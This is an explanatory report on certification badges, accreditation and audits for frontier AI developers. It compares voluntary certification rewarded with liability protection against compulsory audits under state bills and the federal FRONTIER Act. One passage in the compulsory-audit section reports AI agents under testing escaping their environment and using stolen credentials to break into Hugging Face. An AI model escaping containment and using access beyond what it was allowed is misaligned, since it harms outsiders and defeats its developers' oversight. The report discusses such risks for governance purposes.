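# Government-accredited badges and certification for responsible AI developers: designs and precedents

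## What a government-accredited badge is and who does what in such a scheme

A government-accredited badge for AI developers is a public mark that a company may display after an outside body has confirmed that the company meets a stated safety standard. The badge is government-accredited because a public authority has first examined the outside body and found it competent and impartial. Shoppers already know similar marks. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) mentions the US Energy Star program for efficient appliances and the CE mark on various products sold in the European Union. The proposals for AI mostly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The badge would go to those that keep their safety commitments.

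As of early December 2026, neither the US federal government nor any state appears to issue such a badge to frontier developers. Six companies have promised the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by December 31, but the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Connecticut comes closest, with a pilot program for AI products. Products that pass an outside check earn what Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, calls a "trusted seal of approval."

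### What developers have promised

A safety commitment is a developer's public promise about how it will handle the severe risks of its models, such as their use in a large cyberattack. A developer usually gathers these promises in a safety framework, a published document that sets out which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a set threshold. California requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish such a framework, according to the legislative summary in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that New York and Illinois also impose safety and reporting duties on large developers, and that the Illinois law adds a yearly outside audit.

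The wording of a commitment determines how much of it a certifier can check. In one clause of the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, the companies agree to adopt controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of a model, as quoted by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. (Alignment is the degree to which a model's behavior matches what its developers intend.) Almost any developer that tests its models could say that it complies. A certifier would need to know which tests the company must run, how often, and what must happen when a result is bad. For example, an outsider could check a promise to run a named test before every release and publish the result within thirty days.

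### Why certificates exist

Sellers know things about their products that buyers do not. Cihon and colleagues, drawing on management research, divide this information asymmetry into two problems for the buyer. Before a deal, the buyer has to find a good supplier among several that all describe themselves as good (the selection problem). Afterward, it has to find out whether the supplier is doing what it agreed to do (the monitoring problem). A hospital that buys access to an AI model faces both, and it has to keep monitoring because the developer can change the model or cut back its testing long after the hospital has signed.

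Some qualities of a product are harder to see than others. Credence attributes show up only as a trend across many observations. For example, one user cannot tell from a handful of answers whether an AI system treats different groups of people fairly, but an organization that collects thousands of answers can. Outsiders cannot detect Potemkin attributes however many observations they make, because the evidence is inside the company. Cihon and colleagues give the example of whether a developer rigorously tested a system before releasing it. Many of the promises in a safety framework concern this kind of internal conduct. Independent researchers can probe a released model without anyone's permission, so a certifier adds most where it can examine the company's records and interview its staff.

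A certificate should also change behavior, since a company that can prove to customers that it takes care gets some return on the expense. This works only if the certificate is accurate and its criteria are good, and either condition can fail without the other. Cihon and colleagues use "symbol-substance decoupling" for cases where certified companies do not meet the criteria, and "means-ends decoupling" for cases where companies meet the criteria but the criteria do little for the goal behind them. More diligent auditing would catch a developer that skipped its tests, but it would not help if the tests were the wrong ones.

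To improve accuracy, the same paper recommends repeated assessment by qualified independent assessors who collect their own evidence rather than relying on the applicant's paperwork. It also recommends that failure damage a company's reputation or reduce its sales, and warns that an onerous assessment will deter companies that could have passed. Collecting evidence independently inside an AI company is bound to be somewhat onerous, so a scheme's designers have to decide how much burden to accept in exchange for accuracy.

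### The chain of roles

The scheme begins with a government stating what the certificate is for. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) argues that only governments have the democratic backing to settle what society wants from AI, and that the bodies that write technical standards are the wrong place to do it. It notes that AlgorithmWatch had cataloged more than 170 frameworks for ethical AI, which leaves developers guessing which one the authorities will accept. Once a government has set the goal, standards bodies or expert groups usually turn it into criteria that a certifier can apply.

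An accreditor then approves the certifiers. It assesses whether each certifier has the skill and independence to examine AI developers, but does not examine developers itself. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) do this work across many industries. The International Organization for Standardization's *How to become a certification body* explains that an accredited certifier has undergone an independent check, usually by the national accreditation body of the country where it issues certificates. The International Accreditation Forum in turn monitors its members. AI safety has little accreditation of this kind. Safety claims still rest on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from assessors they choose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*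 (2026).

The certifier examines the developer and issues or refuses the certificate. It may have another organization do the assessment. For example, Cihon and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a consulting firm assesses a corporation's AI system and a government agency grants the certification. The developer applies, opens its records and, if it passes, displays the badge.

The last participants in the scheme are those who rely on the badge. Public and private organizations increasingly write accredited certification into their contracts, according to UKAS's *Certification Body Accreditation*, and a government agency could do the same when it buys AI. An insurer could use a certificate to decide whom to cover and at what price. The Schwartz Reisman Institute report gives the example of Munich Re, which insures against certain failures of AI performance and relies on a separate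 validation service to back the policies. A court might count a certificate as evidence that a developer took reasonable care, and a regulator might inspect certified companies less often.

Without demand from those users, the regulator and auditors have no applications to assess. In summer 2020 the government of Malta launched a voluntary certificate for AI systems. A dedicated authority would review applications and an accredited auditor would confirm the outcome. In most cases the system had to include a "forensic node," software that logs its activity and stores the logs within Maltese jurisdiction. The program relied on demand from public buyers, businesses and consumers to attract applicants. Cihon and colleagues found that nobody had applied by spring 2021. Having a regulator, auditors and criteria in place had not been enough to attract applicants, though less than a year is a short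 trial.

Real schemes often give several of these roles to one body. PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a study commissioned by the British communications regulator Ofcom, compares eleven schemes. In Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic cybersecurity, the National Cyber Security Centre writes the standard and a separate organization, IASME, runs the assessments. The European aviation safety agency, by contrast, both writes the rules for aircraft maintenance firms and approves the firms. A Danish label for data security and data ethics, still in development when Cihon and colleagues examined it, would have had one organization set the criteria, review applications and carry out audits, funded by certification fees. They saw a moral hazard in this arrangement. An organization funded by fees loses income each time it turns an applicant away, and no second body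 would have been checking its decisions.

### Certificates, licenses, audits and declarations

PUBLIC found that "accreditation" is used both for checking a product or its provider against criteria and for checking the competence of the body that does such checks. British online safety law uses the first sense in the term "accredited technology." In a badge scheme, different bodies do these two jobs, so the jobs need different names. A certifier certifies developers, and an accreditor accredits certifiers.

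A license is permission to operate, so a company that lacks a required one must stop, whereas a company without a certificate can continue and leave customers to judge it. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), treats certification that a government requires before release as a form of licensing. The agency thought it impractical to require this for every AI system and recorded a concern that it would favor established companies, though some of those it consulted strongly supported licensing for high-risk models. Several US proposals would license verifiers but not developers.

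An audit is an outside examination of a company's claims or practices against set criteria. It may end in a certificate, or only in a report for the company and perhaps a regulator. In a self-declaration, the company states without any outside check that it meets the standard, and answers for it later if the statement proves false. Makers of telecommunications equipment and motor vehicles widely use such declarations. Cihon and colleagues, who call this self-certification, rate it as easy to run but poor at ensuring that the claim is true. Penalties after the fact can partly make up for this weakness, but they are a weak remedy where the first accident could be catastrophic.

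There is also the matter of what the certificate is about. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a separate standard for each main type of certifier, and one for the accreditors above them:

- ISO/IEC 17011 sets requirements for the competence, consistent operation and impartiality of accreditors, as ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17011* describes.
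- ISO/IEC 17065 applies to bodies that certify products, in the overview that Dougherty, in *Standards and Conformity Assessment*, gives of these standards.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that audit and certify management systems, meaning the procedures by which an organization controls matters such as quality or information security, according to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17021-1*.
- ISO/IEC 17024 applies to bodies that certify the competence of individual people, as IAS's *Personnel Certification Bodies* explains.

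A product certificate for an AI model would mean that a specific version of the model met the criteria. A management-system certificate, such as one under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, would mean that the company has procedures for dealing with risk and follows them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute report warns that people often confuse the two, and with AI the mistake could be serious. A developer with exemplary procedures can still release a dangerous model, and a certificate for one model may no longer be accurate after the next update. The working group therefore wanted joint certificates that cover both a specific product and the management system used to produce it.

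A certificate for a whole organization can cover not only its procedures but also, for example, the actual state of its computer security. Cihon and colleagues rate this type well for accuracy, because auditors have long experience of examining companies, and they rate certificates for individuals poorly, because knowledge of AI methods goes out of date so quickly. These ratings are their own judgments, based on a review of seven programs, several of which had barely started. A badge for "responsible developers" would certify an organization, but the public would very likely assume it also covers the company's models. Its designers have to make sure it does, or print something on the badge that prevents the misunderstanding.

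### The choices a designer has to make

Proposals for AI badges differ mainly in how they answer nine questions.

| Question | Main options |
|---|---|
| What does the certificate cover? | A model or product; a management system; the whole company; individual staff |
| Who certifies? | A government agency; private firms; nonprofits |
| Who approves the certifier? | A government department; a national accreditation body; an industry association; nobody |
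| Who pays? | The developer; all developers through a levy; the government; buyers or insurers |
| Is it voluntary or compulsory? | Open to any applicant; a condition of government contracts; a condition of releasing a model |
| What does the holder gain? | Reputation; sales; cheaper insurance; legal protection |
| How many grades are there? | Pass or fail; several levels |
| How long does it last? | A fixed term; until the model or company changes; as long as continuous checks go well |
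| How does a holder lose it? | Expiry; suspension; withdrawal after a failed check or an incident |

An answer to one question often limits the answers to others. Malta's experience suggests that a voluntary badge has to offer something, such as a safe harbor, which is a legal protection for companies that meet stated conditions. A compulsory scheme can do without rewards but needs a law and somebody to enforce it. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, draws on conversations with experts from other sectors and describes both patterns. Regulation had created the need for certificates in aerospace, nuclear safety, food safety and medical devices, while companies elsewhere had sought them for a competitive advantage.

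Who pays a certifier affects its independence. In the auditee-pays model, the developer chooses and pays its certifier, which spares the taxpayer and lets the supply of certifiers grow with demand. It also gives certifiers a reason to please developers, which can lead over time to capture, where a certifier favors the interests of the companies it oversees. Funding certifiers through a levy or a public budget removes that incentive, but someone must then assign certifiers to companies.

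A badge's grades can measure how well the company did or how much confidence the audit supports, given the access and effort behind it. The second measure is called the assurance level, and a badge should make clear which of the two it uses. Cyber Essentials has two assurance levels. For the basic certificate, a company completes a self-assessment that its board verifies and an outside assessor approves. For Cyber Essentials Plus, a licensed certification body also carries out a technical audit on site. PUBLIC sees tiers as a way for smaller firms to take part, but with the risk that the lowest tier demands too little. Frontier developers are generally not small firms, so this argument for an easy bottom grade is weaker in their case.

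Most of the schemes in PUBLIC's review require periodic renewal, often every year. An AI company may release several models in a year, so a designer could instead tie renewal to each major release, though this would cost more. Withdrawing a badge early is harder to arrange than letting it expire, because someone has to monitor the company between assessments, with access to the evidence and the authority to act on it. The scheme's rules must specify in advance whether the certifier, the accreditor or the government does this.

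## The case for voluntary certification rewarded with legal protection

Some supporters of a voluntary badge think the best reward a government can offer developers is protection from lawsuits. Dean Ball (2025) develops this idea in detail in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Ball, a policy researcher, wrote the proposal while a fellow at Fathom and later advised the White House on AI.

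The lawsuits in question are tort suits, in which people seek compensation for wrongful acts that injured them or damaged their property. The most prominent US proposals for holding AI developers responsible rely on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Ball thinks tort law almost certainly applies to developers already for some harms, though courts have yet to settle which. Cases where a customer misuses a model to hurt someone else are especially contentious, and his proposal would protect certified developers from lawsuits over such misuse.

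### How Ball's scheme would work

A legislature would first create a commission to license private certifiers. In a federal version, some seats would go to officials with relevant expertise, such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress and the president would fill the rest, ideally from outside government. The commission would assess whether each applicant is independent of the AI industry and technically able to do the checks it proposes. Ball would not let the commission write broad rules of its own, in order to keep political demands out of the process.

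Each licensed certifier would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer would choose a certifier, show that it meets the standards, and undergo an annual audit. The certificate would cover the whole company. Ball prefers this to certifying individual models because developers adjust their models almost weekly, and because a company's research practices and internal use of its models matter too.

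In exchange, nobody could sue the developer in tort over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. People could still sue if a model escaped from the developer's own testing environment and defrauded them, or if they had a claim under a civil rights or consumer protection statute. A developer that behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence would have no protection.

A certifier could revoke the certificate of a developer that stopped complying. If a certifier ignored violations, the commission could revoke its license, and every developer it had certified would immediately lose legal protection. Ball designed this to stop developers from flocking to the most lenient certifier, since each could lose its protection if the certifier ignored violations by the others. In a reply to readers of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he conceded that revocation would be "a really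 expensive thing for a state to do" and that only quite serious harm would justify it. He saw this as a reason for certifiers to care most about major harms. The high threshold also suggests that a certifier could be somewhat lax for years without much risk to its license.

### Why supporters prefer it to an agency or the courts

Supporters doubt that government could do this work itself. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* argues that lawmakers without technical knowledge risk writing heavy-handed and ineffective rules, and that independent experts should devise the criteria. Ball worries less about a shortage of technical staff than about money and tools. He acknowledges that the American and British AI safety institutes hired able people, and he expects private certifiers to struggle to recruit too. But Congress has underfunded the Bureau of Industry and Security, which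 runs on outdated computer systems, even though both parties have often supported the US export controls on AI chips that it enforces. Ball fears that an AI regulator could end up underfunded and poorly equipped too. He also thinks that overseers will need AI themselves, for instance to generate new tests or monitor compliance automatically, and government agencies adopt new technology slowly.

A central regulator would also attract lobbyists. Ball worries about AI developers, but at least as much about lawyers, doctors, educators and media companies whose work AI threatens. Any of these groups could press a single powerful agency for rules that protect its members, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review an AI system's output. He would rather have legislatures settle such disputes in the open. Licensing several certifiers for a narrow purpose gives lobbyists a smaller target,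 although they could still lobby the commission itself.

The pace of change is another reason to keep technical detail out of statutes. Several laws and bills defined frontier models by thresholds chosen before "reasoning" models appeared. Ball points out that many of these thresholds would have missed reasoning models, which get much of their ability from additional training after the main training run. A private certifier can revise its tests without waiting for a legislature. Under Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026), a similar bill, a certifier's changes would take effect as soon as it notified the state's commerce commissioner, who would have six months to reject them. A weaker test could therefore be in use for half a year before the commissioner rejected it.

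The idea that certifiers should compete comes from "Regulatory Markets," a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield, now a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. In their version, governments license several private regulators, and each company must choose one but may switch. Ball kept the competition but made participation voluntary. Certifiers would compete on cost and method, and some might specialize, for example in models whose weights anyone can download. The scheme would also compete with ordinary tort law, because developers could stay out and defend themselves in court instead. Because developers would be the certifiers' customers, competition would improve the audits only if the commission can tell a good audit from a lenient one.

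Ball would make legal protection the reward because he thinks developers would value it and because he thinks the liability it removes is a bad way to govern misuse. A person cheated over the telephone cannot sue the phone company. A power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a customer commits a crime with its electricity. AI has an even wider range of uses, so a court could call almost any harm foreseeable. Victims also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese startup's AI agent that ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business had used Manus in a way that hurt someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, however small its share of the blame.

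The comparison with phone and power companies does not fully support Ball's proposal. As he acknowledges, many of those industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. They could not refuse regulation and keep operating, whereas an AI developer could decline certification. Ball also notes that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal vaccine injury compensation program. But that program replaces victims' lawsuits with payments from a fund. Ball's proposal has no such fund, so a victim of misuse would have to seek compensation from the customer, who may be anonymous or unable to pay.

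### From proposal to state law

Fathom turned the proposal into a model for legislation and called the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs). Under its model, the government sets safety goals, and IVOs work out how to measure whether a company has met them. Fathom treats tort protection as an extra that a state may add to the seal of approval. It also wants states to recognize one another's certificates, much as they recognize driver's licenses, so that developers would not have to qualify separately in each state.

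California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, was the first major test of this approach. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the 2025 version would have had the state attorney general designate private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. The certifiers' plans would have had to address dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and models that act on their own or escape their developer's control. Certification would have given a developer an affirmative defense in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. An affirmative defense defeats a claim if the defendant proves it. The only exception was for harm from intentional misconduct.

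The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 10 votes to none in April 2025, according to a Senate floor analysis, but it went no further that year. Axios' *Bill spotlight* reported that October that Fathom planned to bring it back with a different kind of legal protection. As it stood in June 2026, the bill would have created a state commission to write two levels of standards. The lower level covered compliance with existing law, and the higher level was for systems that went well beyond it. Only IVOs, which the Assembly privacy committee's analysis called "super-auditors," would have been the state's recognized experts in judging systems at the higher level. That level was the closest SB 813 came to a badge for unusual care. AI safety groups supported the bill at that stage, and technology trade associations opposed it.

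The version of SB 813 that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, does not include the commission, the two levels or the affirmative defense. According to the text on GovBuddy, the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for removing them. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also post a prominent notice that publishing its criteria does not mean the state endorses any AI system, which would make it hard to market an IVO's approval as a government badge. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome.

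Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. Starting in 2029, it bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state AI law (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). OpenAI supported both measures. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California would be creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

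Connecticut's General Assembly passed HB 5222 in May 2026, and Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* counted the measure as "concrete law" in June. It allows the state's Department of Consumer Protection to approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) for a pilot lasting several years. A University of Connecticut institute will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. A developer whose product passes can use the certificate as evidence in its favor in private civil suits, which Fathom calls "evidentiary support," but the developer gets no immunity.

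Virginia has no scheme yet, so an IVO certificate has no special legal effect there. SB 384 originally provided for the state's information technology agency to license IVOs, according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026). The legislature replaced this with a study, and Governor Abigail Spanberger signed SB 384 and its House twin, HB 797, in April 2026. Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, the enacted SB 384, directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to assess whether an IVO framework is feasible, what it would cost, and whether measurable indicators of risk exist. The report was due on November 1, 2026, but does not appear to be public as of early December. The commission's last scheduled meeting of the year was on November 4, according to the calendar from JCOTS (2026). If the study goes as its backers intend, legislators should have a licensing bill to consider in early 2027, according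 to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

Minnesota's SF 4636, introduced in March 2026, would go further than California's or Connecticut's law. It would give certified developers a rebuttable presumption against liability, meaning a court would assume that the developer is not liable unless the victim's evidence overcomes that assumption. The bill does not appear to have advanced. Ohio legislators also have an IVO bill, HB 628.

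The legal reward has therefore become weaker on its way into law, from the immunity Ball proposed to a piece of evidence. Legislators accepted the rest of the idea more readily. Fathom (2026) reported that the Virginia study passed 84–14 and 40–0.

### One lawsuit under four rules

Suppose criminals use a certified model to write malicious software that shuts down the refrigeration in a food warehouse and spoils $2 million worth of stock. Nobody can find the criminals, so the warehouse owner sues the developer for negligence. The developer's monitoring system had flagged the criminals' account nine days before the attack, but no employee looked at the flag. The certifier's standard required a monitoring system but set no deadline for reviewing flags, so the developer had met the standard even though it was arguably careless.

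Without any law on certificates, the owner would have to prove that the developer had a duty to guard against this kind of misuse, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that the failure led to the loss. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that the duty existed, but if it did, the neglected flag would be strong evidence of carelessness.

Under Ball's immunity proposal, the judge would probably dismiss the case early because the developer held a certificate and a customer had misused the model. The owner could continue only by alleging recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. A habit of ignoring flags could support such a claim, but one overlooked flag might not. If the judge dismissed the case before the two sides had to exchange documents, the owner might never learn that the flag existed.

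The 2025 version of SB 813 offered an **affirmative defense**, which the developer would have had to raise and prove. Once it had done so, it would have won even if the jury thought it careless. Despite the burden of proof, an affirmative defense with narrow exceptions can protect a developer more than immunity with broad ones. The bill's only exception was for intentional misconduct, so a grossly negligent developer could have used the defense, whereas Ball would leave it exposed to liability. The defense also covered injury and property damage in general, including harm not caused by a customer's misuse.

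The Minnesota Legislature's bill creates a rebuttable presumption that the developer is not liable if three conditions are met. The model must have been verified at the time of the injury, the injury must come from a risk that the IVO was licensed to check and did check, and the model must belong to a market that the license covers. In the warehouse case, the developer would get no help if the IVO had examined the model only for risks to children. If the IVO had examined it for cyberattacks, the presumption would apply, and the owner would cite the neglected flag to rebut it. The bill does not specify how strong the rebuttal must be. People who sue for negligence normally have to prove their case anyway, so the presumption might add little unless judges took it to require unusually strong evidence.

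**Mere evidence.** Under California's enacted law, the jury could hear about the audit and weigh it against the flag. The statute does not specify which side the audit should help. An auditor who had warned the developer about its slow reviews might be the owner's best witness. Companies can generally tell a jury that they followed an industry standard even without such a law, so a developer gains little from this rule.

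Most tort suits end in dismissal or a settlement, so these rules work mainly by changing what both sides expect from a trial. If both sides think the owner has a 60 percent chance of winning when there is no certificate, the claim is worth about $1.2 million in a settlement, ignoring legal costs. If telling the jury about the audit lowered that chance to 55 percent, the claim would be worth $1.1 million. Immunity might lower the chance to 5 percent and the value to $100,000. These percentages are invented, but the gap between the last two values fairly illustrates how much Connecticut and California removed from the original offer.

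### Whether protection weakens the incentive to take care

Critics object that a protected developer has no financial reason to do more than the standard requires. In the warehouse case, suppose that reviewing every flag within a day would cost the developer $1 million a year and prevent $5 million in expected harm to other people. A developer that had to pay for the harm would hire the reviewers. A developer with immunity would gain nothing by hiring them unless the certifier required it or customers noticed. One reader of Hyperdimensional told Ball that incentives should depend on outcomes as well as process, because no set of rules can cover every risk. Another argued that liability is one of the best protections against dangers nobody has thought of yet, which the standard therefore omits.

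Ball replied that the threat of liability deters developers less than its defenders suppose. He thinks a catastrophe would bankrupt most developers whatever precautions they had taken, and that companies tend to ignore risks of that size. He made an exception for the largest technology companies, which could afford to pay. For smaller harms, he argued that courts cannot be relied on to decide well, and that bad rulings could badly damage AI development for little benefit. That is a reason to distrust courts, but it does not show that a developer would ignore a $2 million claim.

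Ball also offered to soften the protection. Immunity could apply only to harm below some limit, such as $500 million in property damage, with a rebuttable presumption or no protection above it. Someone would then have to estimate the damage before a trial. A more basic problem is that if developers ignore the largest liabilities, as Ball believes, this version would restore liability for the harms it is least likely to deter while removing it for moderate harms that it might deter. His other suggestion seems better targeted. A developer would become liable after the fact for any harm bad enough to make it lose its certificate, so it could not rely on the certificate to excuse serious failures.

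Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder, defends the exchange on the grounds that certified companies would have to meet a heightened standard of care. He told Axios that the result is "a system of less risk than the industry standard." Whether he is right depends on how much the threat of lawsuits already makes developers take care. If courts would rarely hold developers responsible for misuse, certification could add a good deal of safety while removing little of the existing incentive to be careful. But then immunity would also be worth little to developers, and few would apply for certification. If lawsuits are a serious threat, more developers would apply, but the standard would have to replace a stronger incentive. The scheme works best if developers greatly fear lawsuits but lawsuits do little to improve their conduct. That is possible because court rulings can be unpredictable, so a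 company may fear being sued without knowing what to fix.

A reader from the American mortgage industry described a precedent to Ball. Since the Dodd-Frank financial reform of 2010, lenders have had protection from many legal claims on "qualified mortgages," which meet set requirements for documentation, fees and the borrower's debt relative to income. Lenders can still make other loans but have to be more careful with them. A lender can check from the loan file whether a mortgage qualifies, but an AI certifier would have no comparably settled list of requirements. The reader also warned that even in mortgages, the results of bad decisions may take years to appear.

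Minnesota's bill would tie a certifier's license to outcomes. The commissioner would have to revoke an IVO's license if a model it had verified caused material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent. This would give the IVO a strong reason to look beyond its own checklist and ask about the unread flags. It might also decide that certifying a frontier developer is too risky, since it could lose its license over a single incident. The bill lets the commissioner give the IVO a chance to fix the problem first, which reduces the risk to certifiers but also weakens the threat of revocation.

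## The case for compulsory audits by government-licensed verifiers

Ball's proposal and the state laws that grew out of it let developers decline an outside check. Supporters of compulsory audits see this as the main flaw. A developer that tests its models carefully loses little by applying for a certificate, but one that doesn't would be paying for an assessment it expects to fail. If four of five frontier developers earn a badge, the public still bears the risk of whatever the fifth releases.

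Badges help customers avoid suppliers that lack them, but do little to protect people who aren't customers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A badge on OpenAI's products would not have protected Hugging Face, because the system that attacked it was still being tested. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general cited the attack that September when they urged Congress to put safety testing under federal oversight.

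Outsiders can sue developers after the harm is done. But Ball, in defending immunity, argues that a catastrophe would bankrupt most developers anyway. If so, the threat of lawsuits does little to prevent one, which is at least as good a reason to require audits beforehand as it is to grant immunity.

A private certifier also has little power over its client, which can withhold records, ignore its findings or hire a competitor. A certifier that discovers a dangerous model cannot order anyone to switch it off. A law can require the developer to open its records and authorize a public official to act on a warning.

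Compulsion also creates a problem, because a company that has to buy an audit may look for the most lenient auditor it can find, while one that volunteers usually wants a credible audit. A legal duty guarantees demand for audits, but their quality depends on the details of the law.

### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The most detailed compulsory scheme before Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write the detailed rules and license IVOs.

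The bill covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. To qualify, a risk must involve a single incident that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and those in higher tiers also have the duties of the lower tiers.

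| Tier | Threshold | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an independent auditor every year |
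| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Retain a licensed IVO for ongoing assessment |

Critics say that a similar law in Illinois harms innovation, as Reed (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'*. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says the federal bill focuses only on "the handful of companies" at the frontier (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Companies that large should be able to afford the fees. A developer that just reaches the top tier spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so a hypothetical IVO fee of $10 million a year would add 0.3 percent. The time that safety staff spend answering the IVO's questions may be a more serious burden,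 since few people can do their jobs.

The spending thresholds fit the argument about careless developers less well. As training methods improve, a company could build a dangerous model for much less than $1 billion and never need an auditor. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

### Compliance and adequacy

The yearly auditor and the IVO would do different jobs. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework. If the framework requires a cyberattack test before every release, the auditor looks for a record of that test for each release. The audit report must describe any material deviation from the framework and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority.

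The IVO judges whether the framework and the company's other safeguards are adequate. It might find that the developer ran every promised test but that the tests were too easy to reveal what the model could do. A compliance auditor could pass the same company without making a mistake. Cihon and colleagues call this problem means-ends decoupling, and only an adequacy assessment is designed to catch it.

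Adequacy is much harder to judge, and the bill's definition makes it harder still. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each, so an IVO would have to estimate a model's benefits as well as its dangers. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits a year and has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes easily, although many people would consider that risk intolerable. The test also lets benefits to the developer and its customers offset risks to outsiders, whose protection was a main reason for compulsory audits. The under secretary could set stricter minimum requirements for assessments, but only within this definition.

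### Licenses, access and pay

To get a license, an organization would submit a plan that explains its tests and methods, how it would keep them current, and who would do the work. The under secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate, and could later revoke the license. The yearly compliance auditor would not need a license, only "demonstrated competence," including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

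There may not be enough organizations that could qualify. To avoid requiring assessments that nobody can perform, the bill starts the IVO requirement one year after the under secretary licenses the first IVO with capacity for a client. An IVO could subcontract specialized work, such as biological testing, but would remain responsible for the result. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, what keeps others from entering the market, and how independent they are. If no IVO ever qualifies, the adequacy assessment would never begin, and Congress would have only the yearly report to explain why.

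Auditors and IVOs would both have a right to timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. Developers worry that this would expose trade secrets or help someone steal a model. The bill lets a developer require compliance auditors to read documents on its premises without copying them or taking notes. Restrictions on an IVO must be "narrowly tailored," and the IVO's report must describe any material limit on what it could see. The public versions of the auditors' and IVOs' reports can leave out trade secrets. These rules answer most of the objection, though an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to compare hundreds of test records or defend a disputed finding.

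Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a developer would choose and pay its own auditor. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. That last rule appears only in the section on compliance audits. For independent verification organizations (IVOs), the bill leaves conflicts of interest to the under secretary's regulations. Even with a flat fee, a developer unhappy with its result could hire a different auditor the next year.

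### One developer's year

Suppose the bill has been law for several years and an imaginary developer, Larkspur, is in the top tier. On January 15 its IVO sends a report to Larkspur and the under secretary at the same time, so Larkspur cannot ask for changes before the government sees it. Larkspur's framework requires extra safeguards once a model can carry out an entire cyberattack unaided. The IVO thinks models become dangerous well before that point and recommends a lower threshold.

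Larkspur has 14 days to say what it will do. On January 29 it tells the IVO that it will lower the threshold in June. The IVO has seven days to respond. On February 5 it signs an opinion that June is too late, because Larkspur plans to release a new model in April. By February 14, Larkspur must send this opinion to the under secretary and publish a redacted copy of the January report.

Larkspur could still release the model in April, because the bill does not require the IVO's approval. The under secretary would decide by regulation when corrective action becomes mandatory. Customers, journalists and officials would at least know that the IVO had objected, unless Larkspur could justify redacting the objection.

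In May the compliance auditor finds that Larkspur skipped a test that its framework requires after major updates. The bill requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the US attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each day the violation continues. State attorneys general who have opted in can also sue. Larkspur faces a clearer penalty for breaking its framework than for having a weak one, which gives it a reason to promise less. The under secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks would limit how much Larkspur could weaken its own.

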